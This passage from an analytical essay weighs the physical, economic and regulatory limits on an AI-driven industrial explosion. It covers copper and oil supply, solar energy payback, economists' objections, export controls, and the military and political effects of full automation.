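Copper is harder to replace. People have mined about 800 million tons of it and still use nearly all of that, so doubling the stock of equipment would mean mining about as much again. Binder estimates that if the economy grew to ten times its present size, the copper content of the ore would fall from about 0.49% to 0.15%. Mines would then need more than three times as much equipment for each ton of copper. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper is bound inside common minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, as NASA's team proposed for the Moon.

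These estimates stop at ten times the present economy. Industry would reach that size in about four years if it doubled every 1.2 years, so the estimates cover only the beginning of an industrial explosion.

Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that people have used about half of all recoverable oil, leaving 1.5 trillion barrels. Building an economy five times the size of today's would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. The economy could switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, but at today's costs its doubling time would then be closer to two years than one. Binder allowed for four hours of battery storage for solar power but later agreed with a reader that this was far too little, so his estimate for solar is too optimistic.

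Another reader, commenting on Forethought's post, tried to set a minimum doubling time for a solar-powered factory. By the figures he cited, a panel takes between one and four years to produce the energy needed to make another, so he concluded that the factory could not copy itself in less than a year. The principle is right, but the limit is a little lower. If panels put all their energy into making more panels, and these start work at once:

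doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

If solar panels take one year to generate the energy used to make them, and all their output goes into making more panels, their number doubles in about eight months. If they take four years, it doubles in almost three years. The whole industry would grow more slowly, because factories, mines and vehicles need energy too. This limit applies only to current panels. A commenter pointed out that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles within days.

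New mines also take time. A critic of the same post gave typical figures of more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, almost two years for planning and permits, and over two and a half years for construction. Forethought's author replied that a three-year construction time doesn't force industry to double only every three years, because companies could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. That is true, but they would have to start building when industry was only an eighth of the size it would be when the mines opened. This may be feasible for mines, which are a small part of the economy, but it would be much harder for power stations.

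### Objections from economists

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the world economy probably could not sustain growth of even 30% a year, which would double it every 2.6 years. One reason it gives is that production needs buyers. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, output would grow faster than consumption, profits would collapse, and much of the investment would be wasted.

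Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary demand could therefore support a little over three doublings, provided that people who had lost their jobs still had money to spend. Growth after that would need another purpose, and readers discussing *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested arms races between countries, where spending has no natural limit. Consumption also leaves less output for investment. One Forethought author pointed out that if people went on consuming 80% of output, doubling would take five times as long as the one-year estimate.

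The foundation also argues that models of explosive growth depend on assuming that output rises at least in proportion to capital. If it rises even slightly more slowly, growth eventually fades. Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* explains the usual defence of this assumption, which is that doubling every input should double output because a company can build an identical copy of its factory. This is convincing for factories and robots, but nobody can copy land, ore or sunlight. The assumption is therefore reasonable for the first few doublings but gets weaker as industry fills the available space.

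Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a different objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They argue that the jobs machines can't do well, the "weak links", will restrain growth even if machines improve quickly at everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they find output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

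Part of this enormous disagreement comes from measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, while economists usually measure gross domestic product (GDP), which includes services such as teaching and childcare. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on goods and 80% on services that only people can provide. If goods become 100 times as plentiful and services stay the same, a common formula that weights each by its share of spending gives:

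100^0.2 ≈ 2.5

When factories make 100 times as much, total output rises only two and a half times. If people want goods and services in fixed proportions, the gain is even smaller. But slow growth in services doesn't stop a country from building weapons, power stations or more robots.

The rest of the disagreement is about how much work machines will take over. Jones and Tonetti draw on the history of automation, whereas Binder starts with an economy in which machines already do nearly all industrial work. He argues that people who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. The economists Trammell and Korinek support his view of what full automation would do. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research.

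If one task in 20 still needs people, as Binder allows, industry could grow only 20-fold. At one doubling a year, it would reach that limit in a little over four years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed many of these arguments and found that most were unlikely to settle the question. They considered explosive growth plausible but thought that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. His description is fair because Binder's calculation assumes AGI and then works out the maximum speed of growth.

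### Could governments prevent it?

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the use of robots, but he thinks governments would find it very hard to stop it altogether. If one American state banned robots, companies could build in another. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industry. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they kept the robots and AI out of every other country.

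Forethought's summary of the interview goes further and claims that industry could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. Binder's published calculations don't establish this. The 2017 tables include the cost of the rules in force at the time, but the construction delays he uses leave little time for permits, and his fastest estimates assume no regulatory delay. If permits added two years to every new factory or power station, industry could not double every year.

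His argument about competition is stronger, since each country would have a reason to break an agreement. But a small country that welcomed robot factories would still need chips and machine tools, and the few countries that make the most advanced ones could refuse to sell them. Export controls might delay growth considerably while industry still depended on those imports, but much less once it could make its own chips and tools.

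### Armies and citizens

Military strength depends heavily on what a country can manufacture, and Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in everything from artillery shells to drones. It would need no human workers to make the weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with automated factories could therefore be stronger than a far more populous one without them.

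He calculates that if industry doubles every year, a two-year lead would mean four times a rival's production. The first doubling takes about four years, however, so the same lead at the start would mean only 1.4 times as much. A rival would therefore have some time to respond before the gap became very large.

Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. It suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. It also raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have an advantage, and could win the industrial race after losing the race to build AGI. One possible reason, based on Binder's model, is that a government that can hold down consumption can reinvest more and grow faster.

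Automation could also change how states treat their own people. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this has helped make rulers accountable. He compares people to the horses that worked fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

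Oil states don't all turn out the same way, however. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Binder doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, because the machines that build drones could also build houses and hospitals. Norway's example suggests that citizens would be safer if they secured control over the government and a share of the income from automated industry while the state still needed their work.
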